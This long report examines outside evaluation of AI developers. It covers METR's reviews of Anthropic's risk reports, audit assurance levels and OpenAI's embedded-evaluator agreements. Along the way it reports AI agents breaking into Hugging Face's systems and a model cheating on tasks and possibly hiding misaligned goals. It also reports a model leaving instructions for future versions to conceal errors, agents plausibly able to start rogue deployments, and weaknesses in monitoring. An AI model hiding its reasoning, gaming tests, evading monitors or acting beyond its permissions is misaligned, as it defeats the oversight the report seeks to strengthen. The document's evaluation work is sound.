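The worked example gives a rough estimate of when a weak check is worse than none. Of 1,000 claims that safeguards are adequate, 300 are false. The captured evaluator rejects 90 of these and passes 210. Assume that developers repair whatever the evaluator rejects, and that the public, wrongly 91 per cent confident, stops demanding stricter testing or regulation. The weak check then leads to 90 repairs. Without it, continued public pressure might have exposed and corrected some of the 300. If it would have corrected more than 30 per cent of them, the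 public would have been safer with no check.

The break-even point equals the share of false claims that the evaluator catches, so for the independent evaluator it would be 80 per cent. If people read the captured evaluator's verdict correctly and keep up the pressure, even this weak check is better than none, because its 90 repairs add to whatever the pressure achieves among the other 210.

Much therefore depends on what would happen without the evaluation, which evaluators can try to judge before they accept a contract. If nobody is proposing a stricter check, two weeks with a model and no right to publish may be worth accepting for the faults the evaluation uncovers. But if the developer intends to cite the evaluation as a reason for lawmakers not to require more, an evaluator that cares about public safety has good reason to refuse, or at least to insist on the right to say publicly what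 it did not examine.

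## What have outside reviews of developers' risk reports found and changed?

Outside reviewers have found weak arguments, thin evidence and a few factual errors in Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic has corrected some of them. The reviewers have accepted the company's overall conclusion every time, and there is no public sign that any of their reviews changed a risk rating or stopped a release. Almost all of this record comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic. METR lists five reviews of risk reports between October 2025 and 5 November 2026, all of them of Anthropic's reports.

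### A question that changed the first report

Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025 covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take on their own initiative and that could contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team began work on 20 August. Anthropic gave the team an unredacted draft, a draft review by its own staff, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not passed one of its capability thresholds.

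METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, and asked whether the company could confirm each one. Several concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave its bad intentions out without giving them up. Anthropic first answered that its training had put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

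This is the clearest published case of an outside reviewer changing what a risk report says about the risk. Anthropic's staff found the error, but they looked for it because METR had asked. The correction affected an important part of Anthropic's argument, which relied on Opus 4 being unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

Other changes were smaller. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. METR calls an issue "significant" if it adds real uncertainty to a claim but leaves the report's main conclusion standing. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also explained in more detail how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between one model and the next.

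METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low but had three significant objections. It thought Opus 4 might hold misaligned goals without putting them into words. It also thought the model might recognise a test without visibly reasoning about it, in which case good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. Its third objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as tampering with the training data of future models.

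METR could not directly verify some of Anthropic's evidence, including its estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. To catch misrepresentation, METR planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but it had completed only one interview by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR published its questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

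### Why METR published two versions

In March and May 2026, METR published an original and an updated version of each review because the report under review had changed or was about to change. METR received one version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February and another on 3 March. It reviewed both and recommended that readers use the first review, which assessed the report as originally received. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second version.

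Publishing both versions keeps a record of corrected faults, as Manheim and colleagues recommend. The October review gives the number of issues METR had raised in an earlier draft, but doesn't say what most of them were. From March onwards, readers could compare the two versions and see what Anthropic had got wrong at first.

For the March review, Anthropic showed METR the five passages it had redacted from the public report, shared a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it was less satisfied with the argument. In October, METR had agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it rated and mostly agreed with the other two. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the 3 March version, it agreed with ten of the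 15 claims it rated, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one.

The uncertain claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR pointed to misaligned behaviour, such as cheating on tasks, that was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of the model, and suspected that similar behaviour remained undetected. It also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unaided. For this, Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. Anthropic's August argument would rest on a similar claim.

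Reviewers have dropped some objections after private correspondence with the developer. METR dropped one after Anthropic explained why its new model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic also told METR about methodological faults in an experiment that tested whether the model could complete a suspicious task unnoticed, and said the model had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. Anthropic's report included neither the explanation nor the admission. Readers of METR's review learned about the faulty experiment, but they learned only that METR had accepted Anthropic's explanation for the refusal rate, not what the explanation was.

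METR's most critical review, in May, covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". It objected to the size, framing and coarse answer choices of the 16-person staff survey behind the rating, and its own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could add to the danger by substantially speeding up research before it could do all of the work.

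The miscount was embarrassing for Anthropic, but the small sample did more to limit what the survey could establish. Even if all 16 people had answered "no" and were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with as many as 17 per cent of all the researchers thinking "yes" (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). Correcting the count to 15 valid answers raises that figure only to 18 per cent.

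METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. This later evidence makes the rating more believable but does not show that Anthropic had good grounds for it in February. A developer could also truthfully say that METR agreed with its conclusion and leave out that METR thought the report had failed to establish it, much as HireVue quoted the most flattering sentence from its auditor.

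### A light review and a deep one

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report under very different conditions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* on his blog thezvi, summed up METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

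Anthropic had also asked its own model to review the same section. According to The Next Web, the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. The model under assessment could therefore consult company records that the outside reviewers could not. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that METR had taken on the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and that they expected later reviews to have different terms.

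METR had much more access for the section on automated research. It published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November as part of a larger investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's findings, dates that investigation from 12 August to 29 October. METR's access included test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing use, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to its own summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

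METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger is great. A disagreement about a threshold can matter more than one about the quality of an argument, since developers set thresholds to decide when to take more precautions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further. Based on their findings and her reading of Anthropic's policy, it seemed to her that the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

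METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. With less certainty, it attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

The investigation also seems to have changed the reviewers' minds. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. METR also reported that its view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. If the team had been limited to the company's report, as its colleagues were for the October review, it might have published one of the views it later abandoned.

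The public could check very little of this. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this removed confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. In October 2025, METR had seen far less, but Anthropic's redactions were small and METR considered them reasonable. As METR has gained more access to Anthropic, readers have had to take more of its findings on trust.

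### One assessment of four companies

The reviews described so far began with a text that Anthropic had written, so Anthropic chose the questions and organised the evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR itself chose the question and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and non-public information about the models' capabilities and how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report without giving them editorial control.

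METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against a company's attempts to stop it. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

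This finding is consistent with "very low", though it sounds more worrying, because a small rogue deployment that staff can find and shut down is not a catastrophe. But a reader who saw only the companies' ratings could miss that an outside evaluator thought a small rogue deployment was already plausible. Outside reviewers may therefore add more if they can choose the question instead of only grading the developer's answers.

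The companies influenced the result in less obvious ways. METR depends on good working relationships with them and admits that this affected some of its judgement calls. It was fairly reluctant to challenge redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. METR stands by its findings, and its candour about these compromises helps readers decide how far to rely on the report. But customers and lawmakers cannot tell from the report which of the four companies was the most careful, and the argument that outside checks reward careful developers depends on that comparison.

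### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, a group of AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The outside investigation that followed differed from a review of a risk report because the investigators could study what the agents had done rather than rely on a prediction about what agents might do.

According to Mother Jones, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit carried out the investigation. METR takes no payment for its assessments of developers. OpenAI initially gave the three investigators two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. That gave them at most 18 person-days on site to investigate an incident in which many agents had acted together.

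The investigators had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they described as significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also acknowledged that there were no good methods yet for understanding what a large group of AI agents is doing and why.

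Even with these limits, the investigation could provide good evidence that certain things had happened, but much weaker evidence that nothing else had. A person can check any incriminating message an AI agent finds by opening the record, but if the agent overlooks such a message, nobody may ever know.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the investigation "not exactly a complete study". The criticism is fair, and the investigators had disclosed the main weakness. The investigation would become reputational cover only if OpenAI presented it as a full account of the incident.

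### An incident found while preparing for a review

An outside review can also lead a developer to discover problems before the reviewers have read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three hacking incidents that it had found by searching its test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, disclosed a fourth. The company had relied on an AI agent to decide which records to search, and the agent had missed a set that also involved internet access. Anthropic found that set in August "while assembling transcripts to share with METR", scanned it, and found the fourth incident, which dated from January.

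Anthropic then searched much more widely. An initial scan of about 481 million records picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The result is reassuring, but Anthropic ran the search itself and again relied on AI.

The episode supports the argument that developers check their work more carefully when they expect an outsider to examine it. Anthropic says that it discovered a gap in its earlier search while preparing material for METR, and that it ran the far larger search only after that. METR did not find the incident, and Anthropic might eventually have found the missing records without a review. The benefit did not depend on what METR later concluded or published.

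The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model METR reviewed in March. METR wrote then that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not spent weeks in public use without major incidents. The January incident does not contradict that record, because it took place during a test, but neither METR nor the public knew about it in March. In October 2025, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, so that its claims not to have found any would be more convincing. Whether or not Anthropic acted on this advice, it did not find the January incident until August.

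### How much difference have the reviews made?

Five reviews in a row have accepted Anthropic's main conclusion. A critic might see this as a sign that the evaluator is captured, and the earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is. With its hypothetical figures, an independent evaluator passes 69 per cent of claims and a captured one passes 87.5 per cent. A reader who starts out undecided between the two and treats the five claims as unrelated should, after five passes, be 77 per cent confident that the evaluator is captured. But the claims concern similar models from the same company. If they are either all true or all false, that confidence should be only 59 per cent.

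The content of the reviews is evidence against capture. A captured evaluator would seldom tell the public that its client's evidence was inadequate, as METR did in May, or that the client might already have crossed one of its own thresholds. If a captured evaluator were a quarter as likely as an independent one to publish such criticism, the 77 per cent would fall to 45 and the 59 per cent to 26. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why critics should not count favourable verdicts without reading what the evaluator wrote. The simplest explanation for the agreement may be that the risk from these models was low.

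The reviews have clearly influenced what Anthropic writes. The pilot report changed because of METR's question, and the two-version reviews record further revisions. METR may also have prompted two other changes, though Anthropic's own staff or other researchers could have raised the same points. METR complained in October 2025 and March 2026 that Anthropic had paid too little attention to models recognising tests, and Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its August 2026 argument. Anthropic also updated its threshold for automated research after METR complained that it was overlooking partial automation.

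There is less sign that outside reviews have influenced the ratings. Anthropic attributed the August rise in its misalignment rating to the cybersecurity incidents. METR had been uncertain about the central claim on concealment since March, but that had not led Anthropic to move the rating to "low".

The reviews came too late to stop the release of the models they covered. When METR published its March review, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks. METR published its two reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report came out. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. A review that takes almost three months may also appear only shortly before Anthropic's next risk report is due. Reviews at that pace can improve the next report and warn the public about models already in use. METR also tests some models before release, which warns the developer earlier, but at that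 stage METR does not have the developer's full argument about risk to examine.

Outsiders cannot see the decisions Anthropic made after reading METR's drafts, so METR may have prompted Anthropic to add a safeguard or delay some internal use of a model without anyone announcing it. They also cannot tell which corrections Anthropic's internal reviewers would have secured without METR. Readers of a published review that praises a developer's openness cannot learn from it about any review that a developer vetoed.

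The largest gap in the evidence concerns companies other than Anthropic. Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's joint assessment, but METR lists no review of a risk report from any of them. Anthropic invited criticism and published reports detailed enough to criticise, so it may respond to reviewers better than the average developer would. The current record contains almost no evidence of how a developer would respond to a reviewer who rejected its conclusions.

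## What must evaluators be able to see and publish?

Evaluators need to see enough of a developer's internal records to test its claims independently. They also need to be free to publish their conclusions and to say what they could not examine. How much they need to see depends on the claim. An evaluator can prove that a model can write a working computer virus by getting it to write one. To show that no model inside the company has ever worked against its developers, the evaluator would need records of what all those models did.

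### What a model's answers can show

In black-box testing, the evaluator gives a model questions or tasks and sees only its responses. Stephen Casper and colleagues argue against relying on this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They compare it with white-box access, which lets an evaluator inspect and alter the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and with "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code and the company's own test results. With white-box access, an evaluator can search for harmful behaviour more efficiently, look for its causes, and retrain the model to see what a malicious user could make it do. Outside-the-box access helps the evaluator trace problems to how the developer built the model.

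A black-box test that finds no sabotage can still leave room for many acts of sabotage in deployment. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 10,000 tasks in which it could secretly sabotage the work, and sees no sabotage. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (1 − 0.05^(1/10,000)). If the company's agents carry out a million such tasks a day, they would commit about 300 acts of sabotage a day at that rate. This calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does at work. If the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the result puts no limit on the rate of sabotage at work.

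The timing of the test matters too. Until recently, developers often gave evaluators only the final checkpoint (saved copy) of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and models may notice that they are being tested. Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

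Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but some of OpenAI's own findings support the conclusion. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone who questioned only the finished model could easily have missed this.

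Evaluators also need training records to interpret good results. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, on tests of whether a model resists being shut down. Steidley said that only training data and test logs would reveal whether the developer had trained the model to do well on such a test. If it had, a good score would be little evidence of how the model behaves in general.

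Black-box testing is still useful for exposing dangerous abilities because it is cheap, it reveals few trade secrets, and other people can often repeat it.

### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator who is right about one part of a company can still be wrong about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it. The evaluator may examine the company's best-known model and miss a riskier one elsewhere, such as the version of Claude that Anthropic's contractors used without weapons filters. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

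Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to tell readers how many such errors an auditor could rule out. To compare the levels, suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use.

At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, the auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its chain of thought, switch off its safety filters, interview key staff and see limited internal information. To check the claim about monitoring, the auditor would read the company's description of its monitoring and ask staff about it. This could expose a glaring gap between the company's policy and its documents, but not between its documents and what it does.

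An **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** audit takes months at least and extends to the company's practices. The auditor sees samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, the company's reasons for important decisions, and information on past incidents. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. For the claim about monitoring, the auditor could check that the monitor had covered a sample of agents' logs. This would catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results. The auditor still has to assume that the sample is representative and that nobody at the company is trying to deceive.

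At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, auditors stay for years, with full access to all models and the authority to examine any system or decision. They monitor training and deployment continuously and account for the company's computing power, so a large undisclosed training run would show up as missing computation. They could also follow AI agents' activity in real time and look for agents the company had not listed. Together, these measures would defeat most attempts at concealment.

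At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several separately chosen teams make unannounced inspections, use records that nobody can secretly alter, and check the computer chips for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Even at this level, a completely new method of evasion could succeed.

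They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. Even the highest figure is small compared with the cost of building a frontier model, so secrecy and a shortage of skilled auditors are probably greater obstacles than money.

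AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and this concern is reasonable. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on site, use monitored devices, divide sensitive material between separate teams, or have an AI system summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. Some of these methods are immature. OpenMined, which builds software for examining confidential data, has tested a secure environment with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

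Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can neither observe nor influence, because a developer that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. If a developer refuses access without an adequate reason, they want auditors to count the refusal against it, as auditors in other fields do.

### Making the gaps visible

A reader cannot tell from a favourable verdict which of these levels the evaluator reached. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed that evaluators publish a structured statement, called an audit card, with their results. The card states who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, their access and resources, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. Most of the evaluation reports the researchers studied left out important parts of this information, such as the auditors' backgrounds,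 conflicts of interest and access to the model.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's Risk Report already contained much of what would go on such a card, because the reviewers disclosed how limited their access was. Nobody who read that disclosure would mistake the review for an AAL-2 audit. A card makes it harder for a developer to present a weak check as a strong one, though it does not improve the check itself.

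Redactions need similar treatment. Readers can see from a black bar that something is missing, but not whether it matters. A redaction becomes checkable when someone independent who has read the full text states its scope, the reason for it and its effect on the conclusions. METR's criteria of March 2026 follow this pattern. For instance, an evaluator might state that the developer removed two pages on training methods because competitors could copy the methods, and that those pages held the main evidence for one of the report's five conclusions. Readers could then treat that conclusion with caution and judge the other four on the published evidence. A regulator or board member with the complete report could check whether the statement was accurate.

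The evaluator has to write this statement. If the developer writes it, readers have one more claim that nobody has verified.

A pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows what happens without such a rule. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and they found several weaknesses. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from this summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. A reader therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI removed nothing, a harmless technical detail or the most alarming finding. OpenAI also told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they had not verified this. They said they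 expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

### The promise of employee-like access

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI developer for a period, with access to its internal systems and staff. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged that his company would host independent embedded evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

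Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, welcomed the pledges but warned that they might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify particular safety claims. In October, METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

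"Employee-like" access is an imprecise standard. An employee can search old messages, ask a colleague a casual question and follow an unexpected clue into another team's code, and these freedoms would be very useful to an evaluator. But many employees see only what their own job requires, and none of them can normally publish what they find. A good evaluator would need the same freedom to explore, wider access than most employees have, and the right to publish.

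Doubts about OpenAI's promise grew after the company dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its commitment, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He thinks embedded auditing can work only if auditors have the same access as employees and the company does not simply hire them for a specific job.

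OpenAI describes its programme very differently. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving evaluators "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for checking its current safety claims. A spokesperson said OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

Korbak had inside knowledge of how OpenAI worked with evaluators, which gives his opinion some weight, but as a dismissed employee he may also have a grievance. Boise State Public Radio's report gives no reason for the dismissals, so it is not evidence that OpenAI dismissed the three for supporting outside evaluation. The terms OpenAI later offered evaluators are a better guide to whether it kept its promise.

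### The agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI had already accepted independent assessments of its safety controls in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI cited the Accord but did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

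OpenAI said in general terms that evaluators would receive what each assessment needed, including "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". It listed checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with responsible staff. The table sets out the announced terms, based on accounts by Mowshowitz, UA.News, Mother Jones, Boise State Public Radio and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

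| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment in post-training, the later part of training | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
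| Access | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant code, data, test results and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | Models and safety documentation | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Staff contact | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | General promise of discussions, as the assessment requires | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | General promise of discussions; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
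| Redaction | Confidential material, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential material | Confidential material | Confidential material |
| Publication | Two reports, including limits and questions Apollo could not assess | Findings, after redaction | Findings, after redaction | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo has announced its terms in the most detail. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and they will consider four claims:

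- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property. UA.News reports that it has agreed not to hide data merely because the data could make it look bad. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls OpenAI's consent to public discussion of the work's conditions and limits an essential part of the pilot. It calls the rights to discuss these publicly "meta-transparency".

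METR has a narrower scope but more freedom within it. It can set its own priorities for the chosen training run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this first phase would be less extensive than METR's October proposal.

Goodfire, by contrast, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. Because Goodfire is there to supply expertise and not to check OpenAI's claims, its involvement gives the public little reason to believe those claims.

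### What Apollo may repeat from a conversation

Apollo has also accepted an unusual rule about what its evaluators learn by talking to OpenAI's employees. It may publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has some merit because employees can be mistaken, an evaluator may misunderstand a casual remark, and an attestation gives others a statement they can later hold the company to. But a conversation may be most valuable when an employee contradicts the official account, which is also when the company has the least reason to confirm what the employee said. If Apollo's agreed access does not cover the relevant model or period, Apollo may have no way to look for independent proof either.

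Apollo's right to report a refusal makes up for part of this. Suppose that out of 100 things Apollo hears from employees and cannot prove, 20 would damage OpenAI and 80 would not. Suppose also that OpenAI declines to attest to half of the damaging ones, and to a tenth of the harmless ones because they are confidential. Ten of the 18 refusals would then involve damaging information, so a reader who learns of a refusal should think it about 56 per cent likely that the information was damaging, up from 20 per cent. These figures are hypothetical, but a refusal should raise the reader's estimate as long as OpenAI is more reluctant to confirm damaging information than harmless information. The right to report refusals lets readers know that Apollo had to leave something out, but not what it was.

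### Slack, approved staff and narrow scope

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. No evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list.

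The approved list could greatly affect what an evaluator learns. Suppose 200 people worked on a model, four of them know about a serious problem, and an evaluator can interview 20. If the evaluator chose the 20 at random, there would be a 65 per cent chance that none of them knew about the problem. If the company chose them, the chance could be higher even if the company meant no harm, because managers tend to suggest the people who are best at explaining the official process. The evaluator could improve the odds by choosing people whose jobs made them likely to see problems, but would need to know who those people were.

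This is also why Slack matters so much to the critics. A search for a few words such as "monitor down" could turn up a problem in minutes, and staff did not write the messages for an evaluator to read. But the messages also contain personal matters, legal advice and trade secrets, and METR works with OpenAI's competitors, so OpenAI has good reasons to refuse unrestricted access. It could still let an evaluator propose searches and read the relevant results on a supervised device. When Anthropic had its own model review the company's August report, it let the model search internal Slack channels. An outside evaluator is a greater leak risk than the company's own model, but the example shows that reviewers can make practical use of such material.

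OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It added that evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the list, and that there was a process for getting official statements about things they learned informally.

This answer is only partly convincing. The industry had no agreed standard, but by November there were at least three detailed proposals, from Brundage and colleagues, Apollo and METR. OpenAI knew about METR's proposal, because its own announcement referred to it. The absence of a standard can explain why each evaluator received different terms, but not why OpenAI chose narrower terms than the evaluators had recommended. Mother Jones also objects to the differences between the agreements, but that objection is weaker, because an evaluator who studies a training run needs different material from one who looks for gaps in a set of tests.

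### How far the terms meet the standards

On the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, Apollo's pilot falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It lasts four months, and the evaluators can see training records and intermediate checkpoints, which is more than AAL-1 requires. But an AAL-2 auditor would also review the company's broader practices, examine how it made its decisions, and interview people in several departments. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. METR's alignment assessment is similarly narrow, examining one training run in depth. Transluce's announced access is closer to AAL-1. Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, does not fit the scale.

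The rules on disclosure are better than the rules on access, at least for Apollo. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain how each redaction affects Apollo's conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them, only three months after a pilot in which evaluators could not reveal redactions. Apollo can also list the questions it could not answer and the attestations it did not get. These disclosures would cover most of an audit card if they also included the evaluators' names and conflicts of interest.

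The remaining weakness is that OpenAI can redact the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo might publish a finding that training did or did not give a model a reason to deceive, but little of the evidence for it. Readers would then have to trust Apollo, as they had to trust METR's redacted report on Anthropic's research in November.

By these measures OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, and Transluce has said that its access does not compare with an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that the promise has not been kept but still welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI chose credible partners and let them in voluntarily. The agreements let these evaluators see more than an ordinary test before release would, but the public should expect less from this access than the word "employee" suggested.

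### The argument in December

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an independent mediator quickly settle disagreements over access. In early December, Apollo and OpenAI instead argued on social media about Apollo's access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

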